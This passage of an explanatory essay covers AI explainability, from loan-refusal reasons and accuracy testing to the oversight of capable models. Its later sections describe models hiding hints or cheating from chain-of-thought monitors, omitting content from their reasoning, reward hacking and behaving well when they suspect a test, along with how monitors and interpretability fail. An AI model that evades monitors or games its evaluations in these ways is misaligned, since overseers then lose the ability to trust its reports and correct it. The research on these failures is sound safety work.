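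American lenders have long had this kind of choice. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system may select its reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of applicants who just passed or of all applicants. The applicant in the example has 52 points for income and loses 20 for late payments. Suppose that applicants who just passed average 65 points for income and lose 24 for late payments, while all applicants average 58 and lose 5. The applicant is then below the first average only on income, but is furthest below the second on late payments.

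| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on late payments | Main reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 65 − 52 = 13 | None (4 points better) | Income |
| All applicants | 58 − 52 = 6 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Late payments |

The comparison group matters most to an applicant whose credit record wrongly includes a stranger's late payment as their second. If the letter cites late payments, the applicant would probably check their record and find the mistake. If it cites income, they might not. Both letters would be truthful, and this problem arises even with an interpretable model that has only two inputs.

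To stop a bank from choosing the most convenient explanation for each applicant, regulators could prescribe an explanation method, or require the bank to use the same method for all applicants and disclose it. The prescribed method still wouldn't be the only correct one, and a method that suits credit scores might suit hiring badly. Independent access to the model is a more thorough remedy, because an examiner who can submit altered applications can test which facts matter without relying on the bank's account. The EU court's procedure for secret material could put such evidence before an authority, but only after somebody has brought a case.

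### When someone else holds the evidence

In CK's case the phone company made the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. A company in that position may know only that the score was low. Many organisations buy scores or software from companies that treat the details as trade secrets. The EU court's broad reading of automated decisions allows people to pursue the scoring company directly.

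The AI Act and Colorado's law put the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. In Colorado, the developer must give the user the information it reasonably needs to meet its duties to consumers, in a form that protects trade secrets, and must say so if it withholds anything. But the user only has to pass on the details of the system and its data that the developer gives it. An applicant could therefore get a reply that omits the fact they need without either company breaking the law. If the user withholds its own trade secrets, it must tell the consumer that it has done so.

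General-purpose language models may widen this gap. A bank that built its own credit model has the training data and can test the model on altered applications. If it sends applicants' documents to another company's language model, it can still vary the documents and see how the answers change, but it cannot inspect the training data or the calculations. It may also be unable to repeat an old decision after the supplier updates the model. The bank can protect itself by keeping a copy of every input and output and by requiring access to old versions in the contract. Colorado requires both developers and users to keep the records they need to demonstrate compliance for at least three years. Version numbers are one example of such records, but they are of little use if the bank can no longer run those versions.

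### What greater accuracy would change

When a model becomes more accurate, fewer people are wrongly refused, but those who are probably need an explanation more. Suppose 200 of a bank's 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a better model reduces this to 10 in 1,000. Each appeal would be much less likely to uncover an error, so the bank would probably start to treat appeals as a formality. The ten people wrongly refused would then need an explanation to show why their cases were not among the 990 correct refusals.

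The bank may also not know how many of its refusals are wrong, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Refusing someone who would have repaid therefore does not lower the model's measured accuracy. Banks can estimate these errors, for example by approving a few randomly chosen applicants they would normally refuse, but otherwise the refused applicants are among the few people who can notice them.

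Some errors come from the data rather than the model. If the bank has attached a stranger's late payment to the applicant's file, a model that weighs late payments perfectly will still refuse the loan. Very capable systems might make such mistakes rarer by noticing that the payment doesn't fit the rest of the file. The applicant can settle the matter immediately, but only if they know about the late payment.

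Applicants whom a model correctly rates as unlikely to repay need advice about what to change at least as much as those it rates wrongly. Greater capability could make good advice harder to give. If a model combines small amounts of evidence from thousands of facts, the nearest counterfactual may be many slight changes that nobody could make on purpose. But a system that modeled how jobs, savings and debts affect one another could search for a plan that the applicant could carry out, which the 2017 formula cannot do.

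Lazar's argument is about who exercises power and on what authority, and measuring a system's accuracy cannot settle either question. The argument probably becomes more important as systems improve, because organisations will hand them more decisions and keep fewer officials who could answer for the results. A bank could meet much of this demand for accountability with published rules, outside audits and test results, without explaining individual refusals.

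## Whether tested accuracy can replace explanation

Several philosophers and computer scientists hold that people can use an AI system without explanations if tests show that it is accurate enough, even for decisions about illness or credit. Their case has five premises:

1. What matters most about a way of making decisions is how good the results are.
2. Tests can show how reliable a system is, even if nobody can follow its calculations.
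3. People already rely on methods that nobody can explain, including their own judgement.
4. Developers and users can achieve the other purposes of explanation by different means.
5. The most accurate systems tend to be opaque, so insisting on explanations costs accuracy.

If all five premises are true, a rule against opaque systems leaves some people with worse decisions and gives them little in return. The premises come from different writers, and some of those writers would not accept the whole argument.

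### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium, they were still uncertain how it stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. Structural engineers know far more about what makes a bridge stand, so it is reasonable to expect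 them to explain their decisions.

London also rejects the usual lesson of the pneumonia project. The asthma rule accurately predicted deaths under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to send home, a task nobody had tested it for. London would therefore approve each system only for specific uses, as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions, and test it against current practice in prospective trials.

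This is a good rule, but somebody still has to notice that predicting deaths and deciding whom to admit are different tasks. The pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read what the model had learned about asthma. A trial might have exposed the problem too, but only after hospitals had sent some asthma patients home. The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard of evidence, because a randomised trial shows that a drug improves patients' health, whereas most accuracy tests show only that a model's outputs match existing records.

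In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that people can't explain how they do most things either, and that regulators should judge neural networks by their performance. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* defends this view, but suggests that a bank could run a second algorithm to explain a refused loan. This would give the applicant only a post-hoc explanation.

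The law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) makes the same comparison with loan officers and concludes that generative AI can mostly meet the standard of explanation that people expect of these officers. But it warns that a language model's own account of why it gave an answer is almost certainly inaccurate, so the main reasons would have to come from another source.

### Reliability as grounds for belief

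*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable in this sense, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose it calculates is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

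The theory requires more evidence of reliability than a high test score, including checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and the judgement of experts. Buijsman illustrates the role of experts with a system that rates criminality from photographs of faces. The system might do well on a technical test but would still not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

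Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem. If one algorithm draws a heat map to explain another, people need a reason to believe the heat map, and the algorithm that drew it may be just as opaque. This objection is fair for post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to an interpretable model such as a points table, which needs no second algorithm to explain it. A post-hoc method could also earn trust by Durán and Jongsma's own standard, through tests such as randomising a network's weights to see whether its heat maps change. They themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of evidence for reliability.

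Doctors can accept a reliable prediction and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons to fear black-box algorithms.

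Maya Krishnan defended the fourth premise in 2020 by considering several purposes of explanation. She argued that people can justify relying on a system by pointing to its reliability. They can detect discrimination by comparing its results across groups, and use statistical methods to correct any bias. To combine a system's output with their own judgement, they mainly need to know which facts it considered. Her answer on discrimination is the strongest, since bias is easier to see across many decisions than in one. Her answer on combining judgements is weaker. Buijsman notes that in experiments, giving people scores for the importance of each fact improved their decisions little or not at all.

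### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Likewise, refusing a loan calls for an explanation whether a person or a machine does it, while a move in Go does not.

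For decisions that don't need reasons, Robbins thinks accuracy is enough. One example is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and did so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins argues that it can't do harm, because an operator working without it would also have missed any case it misses. But Robbins acknowledges that operators might start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, and miss cases they would once have caught.

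Robbins would not use machine learning for decisions that do need reasons. A person can judge an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that programmers could then write those considerations into ordinary software, leaving nothing for the machine to learn.

This "catch-22" is less of an obstacle than it seems. A bank may know that income and late payments are proper grounds for a decision without knowing how much each should count, which logistic regression learns from past loans. People can also recognise a bad reason, such as a hospital's name printed on a scan, without a complete list of good ones. Robbins's main claim doesn't depend on the catch-22, and it implies that making a system more accurate does not remove the need to explain a refusal.

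### Whether explanations cost accuracy

Many writers have assumed that people must choose between accuracy and explainability. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a typical statement that deep neural networks and random forests are accurate but hard to explain, while linear and logistic regression are easier to explain but usually less accurate. Robbins also assumes that explainable systems would be less powerful.

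Rudin, who wants interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The Next Web (2020) reports that the trade-off depends on the problem and the kind of data available. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. Rudin also argues that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. This gives developers a good reason to look for a simple model, and the pneumonia researchers found one, but it doesn't guarantee that others will.

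Buijsman cites four studies comparing accuracy with explainability and says such work has found no clear inverse relation between them. One of these, *It's Just Not That Simple* by Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), tested how well people understood models in two areas of public policy, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output. People could understand opaque models just as well as interpretable ones, partly because more information about a model sometimes confused them. The result counts against both sides of the debate, because replacing an opaque model with a simple one may not reduce accuracy but also may not help the people who use it understand it any better.

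Most of this evidence concerns data that fit in a table. Nobody has shown that a model simple enough to follow can read X-rays or legal documents as well as the best neural networks. The trade-off therefore looks weak for credit scoring and much stronger for systems that process images and language, where AI has advanced most.

Yampolskiy argues that for very capable systems the conflict is unavoidable. If a decision depends on billions of factors, a complete explanation is little more than a copy of the model, and a shorter one leaves out something that contributed. A system could make only decisions that people can understand, but then it sometimes couldn't make the best one. This argument shows at most that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and understandable. Many people who ask for an explanation don't need a complete one. For example, an applicant whose file contains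 a stranger's late payment only needs to know that the payment is there.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose testers try a system on n cases and it never fails. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, testers set this chance at 5 per cent:

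(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
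| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank that decides 200,000 applications a year could therefore test its model on 1,000 of them, find no errors, and still make as many as 600 errors a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how an error affects the applicant.

The limit is also looser for any group that makes up a small part of the test. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases involve patients with dark skin, a perfect record on those 50 still allows a failure rate of about 6 per cent for them. Robbins mentions a system for detecting skin cancer that outperformed dermatologists but did poorly on dark skin. A good overall score can hide such a weakness, but testers can find it without an explanation if they think to test the group separately.

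As systems improve, tests need more trials to distinguish a good system from a better one. A system that fails once in 2,000 cases has about a 61 per cent chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 99 per cent chance. If both pass, the test gives little reason to prefer either, although the first fails 50 times as often.

### When conditions change

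The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet later, and that each one provides new information. A thousand scans from the same hospital machine reveal little about how a system handles scans from a different machine.

Suppose a system always fails on images from a certain scanner, and the test included none of them. The system could pass 1,000 trials without failing, which would suggest a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. That limit would be correct for the hospital where the system was tested, but at a new hospital that takes 5 per cent of its images with that scanner, the system would fail on at least 5 per cent of cases, more than 16 times the limit. Durán and Jongsma give the real example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen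 hospital.

Using a system can also change the conditions it works in. Applicants may adapt to a lending model once they learn what raises their scores, and a hospital that acts on a risk score changes which patients get intensive treatment. The supplier may also update the model, and the earlier accuracy record then describes a partly different system.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity matters in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings. If developers know that a model relies on the type of scanner, they can predict where it will fail before testing it at a new hospital. However, common explanation methods have often failed to reveal signals that nobody already suspected. A hospital that can't get a dependable explanation can test the system on its own patients before using it and keep checking the results afterwards.

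### Mammograms and hurricanes

Breast cancer screening shows how far a field can go with evidence about results. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to one that used AI. The AI rated the risk in each mammogram and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk mammograms.

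*The Lancet Digital Health* reported in 2025 that the AI procedure found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists and a similar rate of false alarms. A higher detection rate alone could mean that the AI was finding harmless cancers, so the researchers also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. *The Lancet* reported in January 2026 that there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result was good evidence that the AI procedure did not miss dangerous cancers more often than the standard one.

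The trial supports London's claim that results can justify using a system whose calculations nobody can follow. But it tested a procedure in which a radiologist still looked at every image, so it doesn't show that the AI would do as well alone. The marks also gave radiologists a quick way to check what the AI had found, even though they didn't explain why an area looked suspicious.

Weather forecasters get their results much faster. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are now, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the centre ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reported that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths better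 than the centre's official forecasts that season, by up to 30 per cent at five days, and had roughly matched them on storm strength.

Forecasts don't affect hurricanes, so forecasters can score every prediction within days. But a season's many forecasts cover only a few storms, and errors on the same storm are not independent. A long list of good forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than its length suggests, especially for a storm unlike any in the record.

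Track records can replace explanations most easily where errors become known whatever the system decides. A cancer screening programme, for example, eventually learns of most of the cancers it missed, although this can take up to two years. Lending is a poor case because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### From an accurate system to a good decision

Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that results are what matter, but replies that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the final decision. In most high-stakes settings a person decides after seeing the system's output, as the EU's AI Act often requires. In the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people helped by a far more accurate AI were right 53.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than people working without it.

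Defenders of the accuracy-first view could answer that organisations should test the person and the system together, as the Swedish trial did, or take the person out of the decision. Explanations also might not solve the problem. Buijsman blames the poor results of common explanation methods on their failure to make systems understandable. The more successful experiments, such as the maze experiment, support explanations that make an answer easy to check, but not a general requirement to explain.

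Buijsman's other reply is that people need explanations to contest mistakes. An affected person may accept every fact in the file but object to how the system combined them. To argue against that reasoning, they need to know what it was, and test results and access to the data don't show them. One proposal would let people suggest a different rule and have the system give reasons for its own. Buijsman doubts that this would work with an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly where its decision boundaries are, and it would be hard to show why the alternative was better.

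Developers have a similar difficulty when they try to prevent the mistake from happening again. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. The moon's shape and colour made the cause easy to guess, but the causes of many errors are harder to guess. Buijsman admits that it may be partly "wishful thinking" to expect explanations to lead to precise repairs, since developers can do little to an opaque system except retrain it on different data. The paper also gives no measurements of how much faster organisations correct systems they can explain. The argument is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the finding that people use accurate advice badly.

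### Designs that keep the decision explainable

Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the final decision but not necessarily of the AI system. People can then use an opaque system as long as its output is not the decision itself or close to being the decision. Buijsman describes three arrangements that meet this condition.

In the first, an AI system helps doctors investigate possible sepsis by suggesting hypotheses and recommending the tests that would most reduce their uncertainty, rather than giving them a verdict to accept or reject. The doctors base the diagnosis on test results that they understand and can explain to the patient without mentioning the AI. This works only if they can still tell which tests a patient needs, because if the AI leaves out a test and nobody else orders it, its result can't correct the diagnosis.

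A second Swedish mammography study, by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI system. The remaining radiologist read each image independently, and in Buijsman's account either the radiologist or the AI could send a woman for further tests. This saved work and found more cancers. The later tests provided grounds for the diagnosis, but they could not show why the AI had flagged a particular image. A woman flagged only by the AI would wait anxiously without anyone being able to tell her exactly why she had been flagged.

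The remaining example comes from a health insurer. An AI system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high enough scores, checking a sample to make sure the system remains accurate. Employees examine the rest without help from the AI and are told only that these cases are complicated. They approve many of them, and anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from the person who made the decision. People whose claims the system approved have no reason to contest the result.

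A bank could use the same arrangement by letting its model approve the safest applications and giving the others to loan officers who don't see the score. A person would then make every decision to refuse. But the model would still determine who faced closer scrutiny, and if it sent more applications from one group to the officers, that group would wait longer and probably be refused more often. The bank would have to monitor who gets automatic approval as well as who gets refused.

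The arrangement also leads to more avoidable mistakes as the model improves. Suppose the bank passes 300 difficult applications to officers who decide 70 per cent of them correctly, while the model would have decided 90 per cent correctly. The officers make 90 mistakes where the model would have made 30, so the bank makes 60 extra mistakes, some of them wrongful refusals, in order to be able to explain every refusal. If the model's accuracy rose to 99 per cent, there would be 87 extra mistakes.

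### What the two sides still dispute

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, even after accounting for problems with reliance and correction, any objection to using it must rest on values such as autonomy and legitimacy rather than on results. Buijsman also doesn't treat explainability as an absolute requirement, because no current method can properly explain the most capable systems, so a strict rule would keep them out of high-stakes work. For automatic approvals, reliability is enough justification.

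This brings Buijsman close to Durán and Jongsma, who want doctors to deliberate about reliable results before they act. Blackman, reviewing the arguments about medical AI in 2025, similarly finds the case against opaque systems that act on their own compelling, but argues that it doesn't extend to all medical AI that lacks explanations. The remaining dispute is mainly about decisions that harm someone, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a claim, when an opaque system would make them more accurately than any person who could explain them.

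## Explanations for overseeing systems whose work people cannot check

Testing a system's accuracy requires someone who can tell right answers from wrong ones, if only in hindsight. But when an AI system writes a research plan or changes thousands of lines of a company's software, the people who asked for the work may be unable to tell whether it is any good. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however hard the proof was to find. For most other work beyond their own ability, people have to judge the process that produced it. They can read the reasoning a language model writes before its answer, or examine the calculations inside the model.

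Questioning a model or looking up its answers is not enough to check its work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions that are hard to answer without special knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of them. All the participants could question the model as much as they liked, and half first read its arguments for both answers. Those arguments helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but did not improve accuracy overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

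In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and followed the model when they didn't, a strategy that works only as long as people know things the model does not.

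### Planting a hint

A language model's chain of thought, or stated reasoning, is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. This text looks like a ready-made explanation. To test whether it is faithful, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they introduce one themselves.

They first ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B. Then they ask again and add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. They ignore the cases where the answer doesn't switch to C, because nothing shows that the hint had any effect on them. The score is

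faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If a model switches on 30 questions and acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, it scores 40 per cent.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and these models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

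Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent of the runs that contained one. The share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. So larger models do not inevitably have low faithfulness. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart.

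In a keyword count from the same research, models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

A low score doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look again at C and find a sound argument for it, and the model might then state only the argument. A model can also mention a hint that made no difference to its answer. The test measures one kind of omission, on short questions that the model could often have answered without writing out any reasoning.

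### The case for keeping reasoning readable

An incomplete account can still help people catch misconduct. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by some forty researchers, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They propose that an automated monitor read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that a developer can block the action or look at it more closely.

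*Chain of Thought Monitorability* bases its main argument for reading a model's written reasoning on how language models work. Nearly all of them are Transformers, which process each word through a fixed number of layers, with information moving only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result as the starting point for more work, the model has to write it down as text and read it back in. A long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. If the most dangerous actions need long planning, some of that planning will be written down. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. The paper treats this habit as useful but much less dependable than the need to write.

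Models do not reliably disclose their own cheating. The Decoder reported that when AISI studied how models cheat in tests of their hacking skills, the models rarely flagged the cheating in their reasoning. When asked about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text. Korbak and colleagues list several ways in which developers could lose their current ability to read a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning in plain English. Training on the reasoning itself may be worse, because a model that loses reward for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. Some new designs would let a model reason at length in numbers, without any text.

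"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure how much monitors can learn from each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes less informative during training. But the paper does not recommend protecting readable reasoning in every case, since training a model to reason differently might make it safer.

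### Whether the reasoning is getting less informative

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for one of these properties. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

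The argument from necessity weakens as a model becomes able to work out more without text, because fewer dangerous tasks then require it to write out a plan. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore holds that developers can't base a safety argument on stated reasoning until they have shown what a model can do without it. Sabotage differs from solving a mathematics problem, though, and a plan that unfolds over days of work with many tools probably still needs far more than 40 minutes' worth of unwritten thought.

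AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result shows that they have this ability but not how often they use it.

Cost works against readable reasoning too, because developers pay for every word a model writes. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, and its reasoning on difficult science questions became less complete and less clear. They then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output predictable. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, and each pair earns

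rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output and |oᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but only 0.2 on average across all the reasoning texts for that prompt. The bracket is then log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, which is positive. If the output is equally likely after any of the texts, the bracket is log 1 = 0, and the model earns nothing for reasoning that has no bearing on what it does. A further term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given text, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

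This recovered 56 per cent of the lost quality while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in length. The researchers also tried the method on a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it from a monitor. The new training raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised the detection rate to just 3.9 per cent. The decline that AISI measured is therefore not inevitable, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating and the models tested were much weaker than those AISI was worried about.

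### Reading the internals

If a model's text may leave things out, people can try to examine its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that researchers must learn to do this before very powerful systems arrive, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or 2027. Otherwise, he said, people would hand enormous responsibility to systems whose workings they don't understand. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's flaws, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for such methods to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

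Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can reliably detect deception. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda points out that current methods capture only part of what happens in a model, and that researchers can't tell what they have missed because they have no correct explanation to compare with theirs. Finding a sign of deception would therefore be informative, but the absence of such signs would be only weak evidence that a model is honest. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests will be highly reliable either, and recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

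The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei describes what people would need to trust very powerful systems, while Nanda predicts what they will probably get. The evidence so far fits Nanda's prediction better. In the hidden-objective audit, for instance, reading the model's activations rarely revealed the planted motive. Korbak and colleagues, including Nanda, also wrote that turning this research into dependable oversight tools would take further breakthroughs.

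In safety assessments, developers have used models' internals mostly to follow up particular suspicions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic used the activation descriptions that had helped to explain the model's stray answers in Russian. These descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes took a situation for a test without writing this anywhere, which neither its behaviour nor its stated reasoning could have revealed. A few months earlier, in assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests. The model misbehaved more often with some of these changes, so its good conduct had probably depended in part on suspecting that it was being tested.

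Such findings can change how much confidence a test deserves, but they haven't become the basis of the safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, on eight main claims. None of them is that someone has read the models' internals and found them safe. The eight include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of harm.

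### When a model suspects a test

A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested matters because most evidence about its aims comes from watching what it does in invented situations. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and examined whether the models could tell such a simulation from real use. The newest models often suspect that they are in a simulation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

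A test could provide much weaker evidence if the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials without misbehaving, which would normally put the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour at 0.3 per cent. Suppose also that it considers that it might be in a test in 960 of those trials and, as a worst case, that it always behaves well when it does so. Only the other 40 trials then provide evidence of how it behaves without that suspicion, and the upper limit for those situations rises to about 7 per cent.

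The worst case may be far from the truth, because a model can notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have anyway. A model that suspects a test as often in real use as in the laboratory would also behave the same in both. Testers need to know whether the suspicion changes the behaviour, and they can't learn this from good behaviour alone. More realistic tests help for a while, but a more capable model may recognise them from smaller inconsistencies.

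Outside reviewers have raised this problem repeatedly in 2026. In March, the independent evaluator METR (2026) said its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was partly that test awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of research in a later round of tests, but listed growing test awareness as a concern. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that when models score well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them to game the benchmarks.

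In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's assessment that its July models posed a low risk (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as fairly lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

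METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its confidence partly on the models' limited capabilities. That reason for confidence is weakening. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

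The clearest reason to expect the need for explanation to rise with capability is that developers lose the safety argument that is easiest to test, which is that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The other two arguments are that the model has no tendency to try and that someone would stop it in time. To show that a capable model has no harmful tendencies, developers need evidence that holds even if the model recognizes a test, and the obvious places to look are its reasoning and internals.

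Developers can reduce the need for explanations by limiting what a model may do. A model that can't reach the internet or change important files needs less explaining, however capable it is. But companies build these systems to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and each restriction makes them less useful for that.

### Other AI systems as checkers

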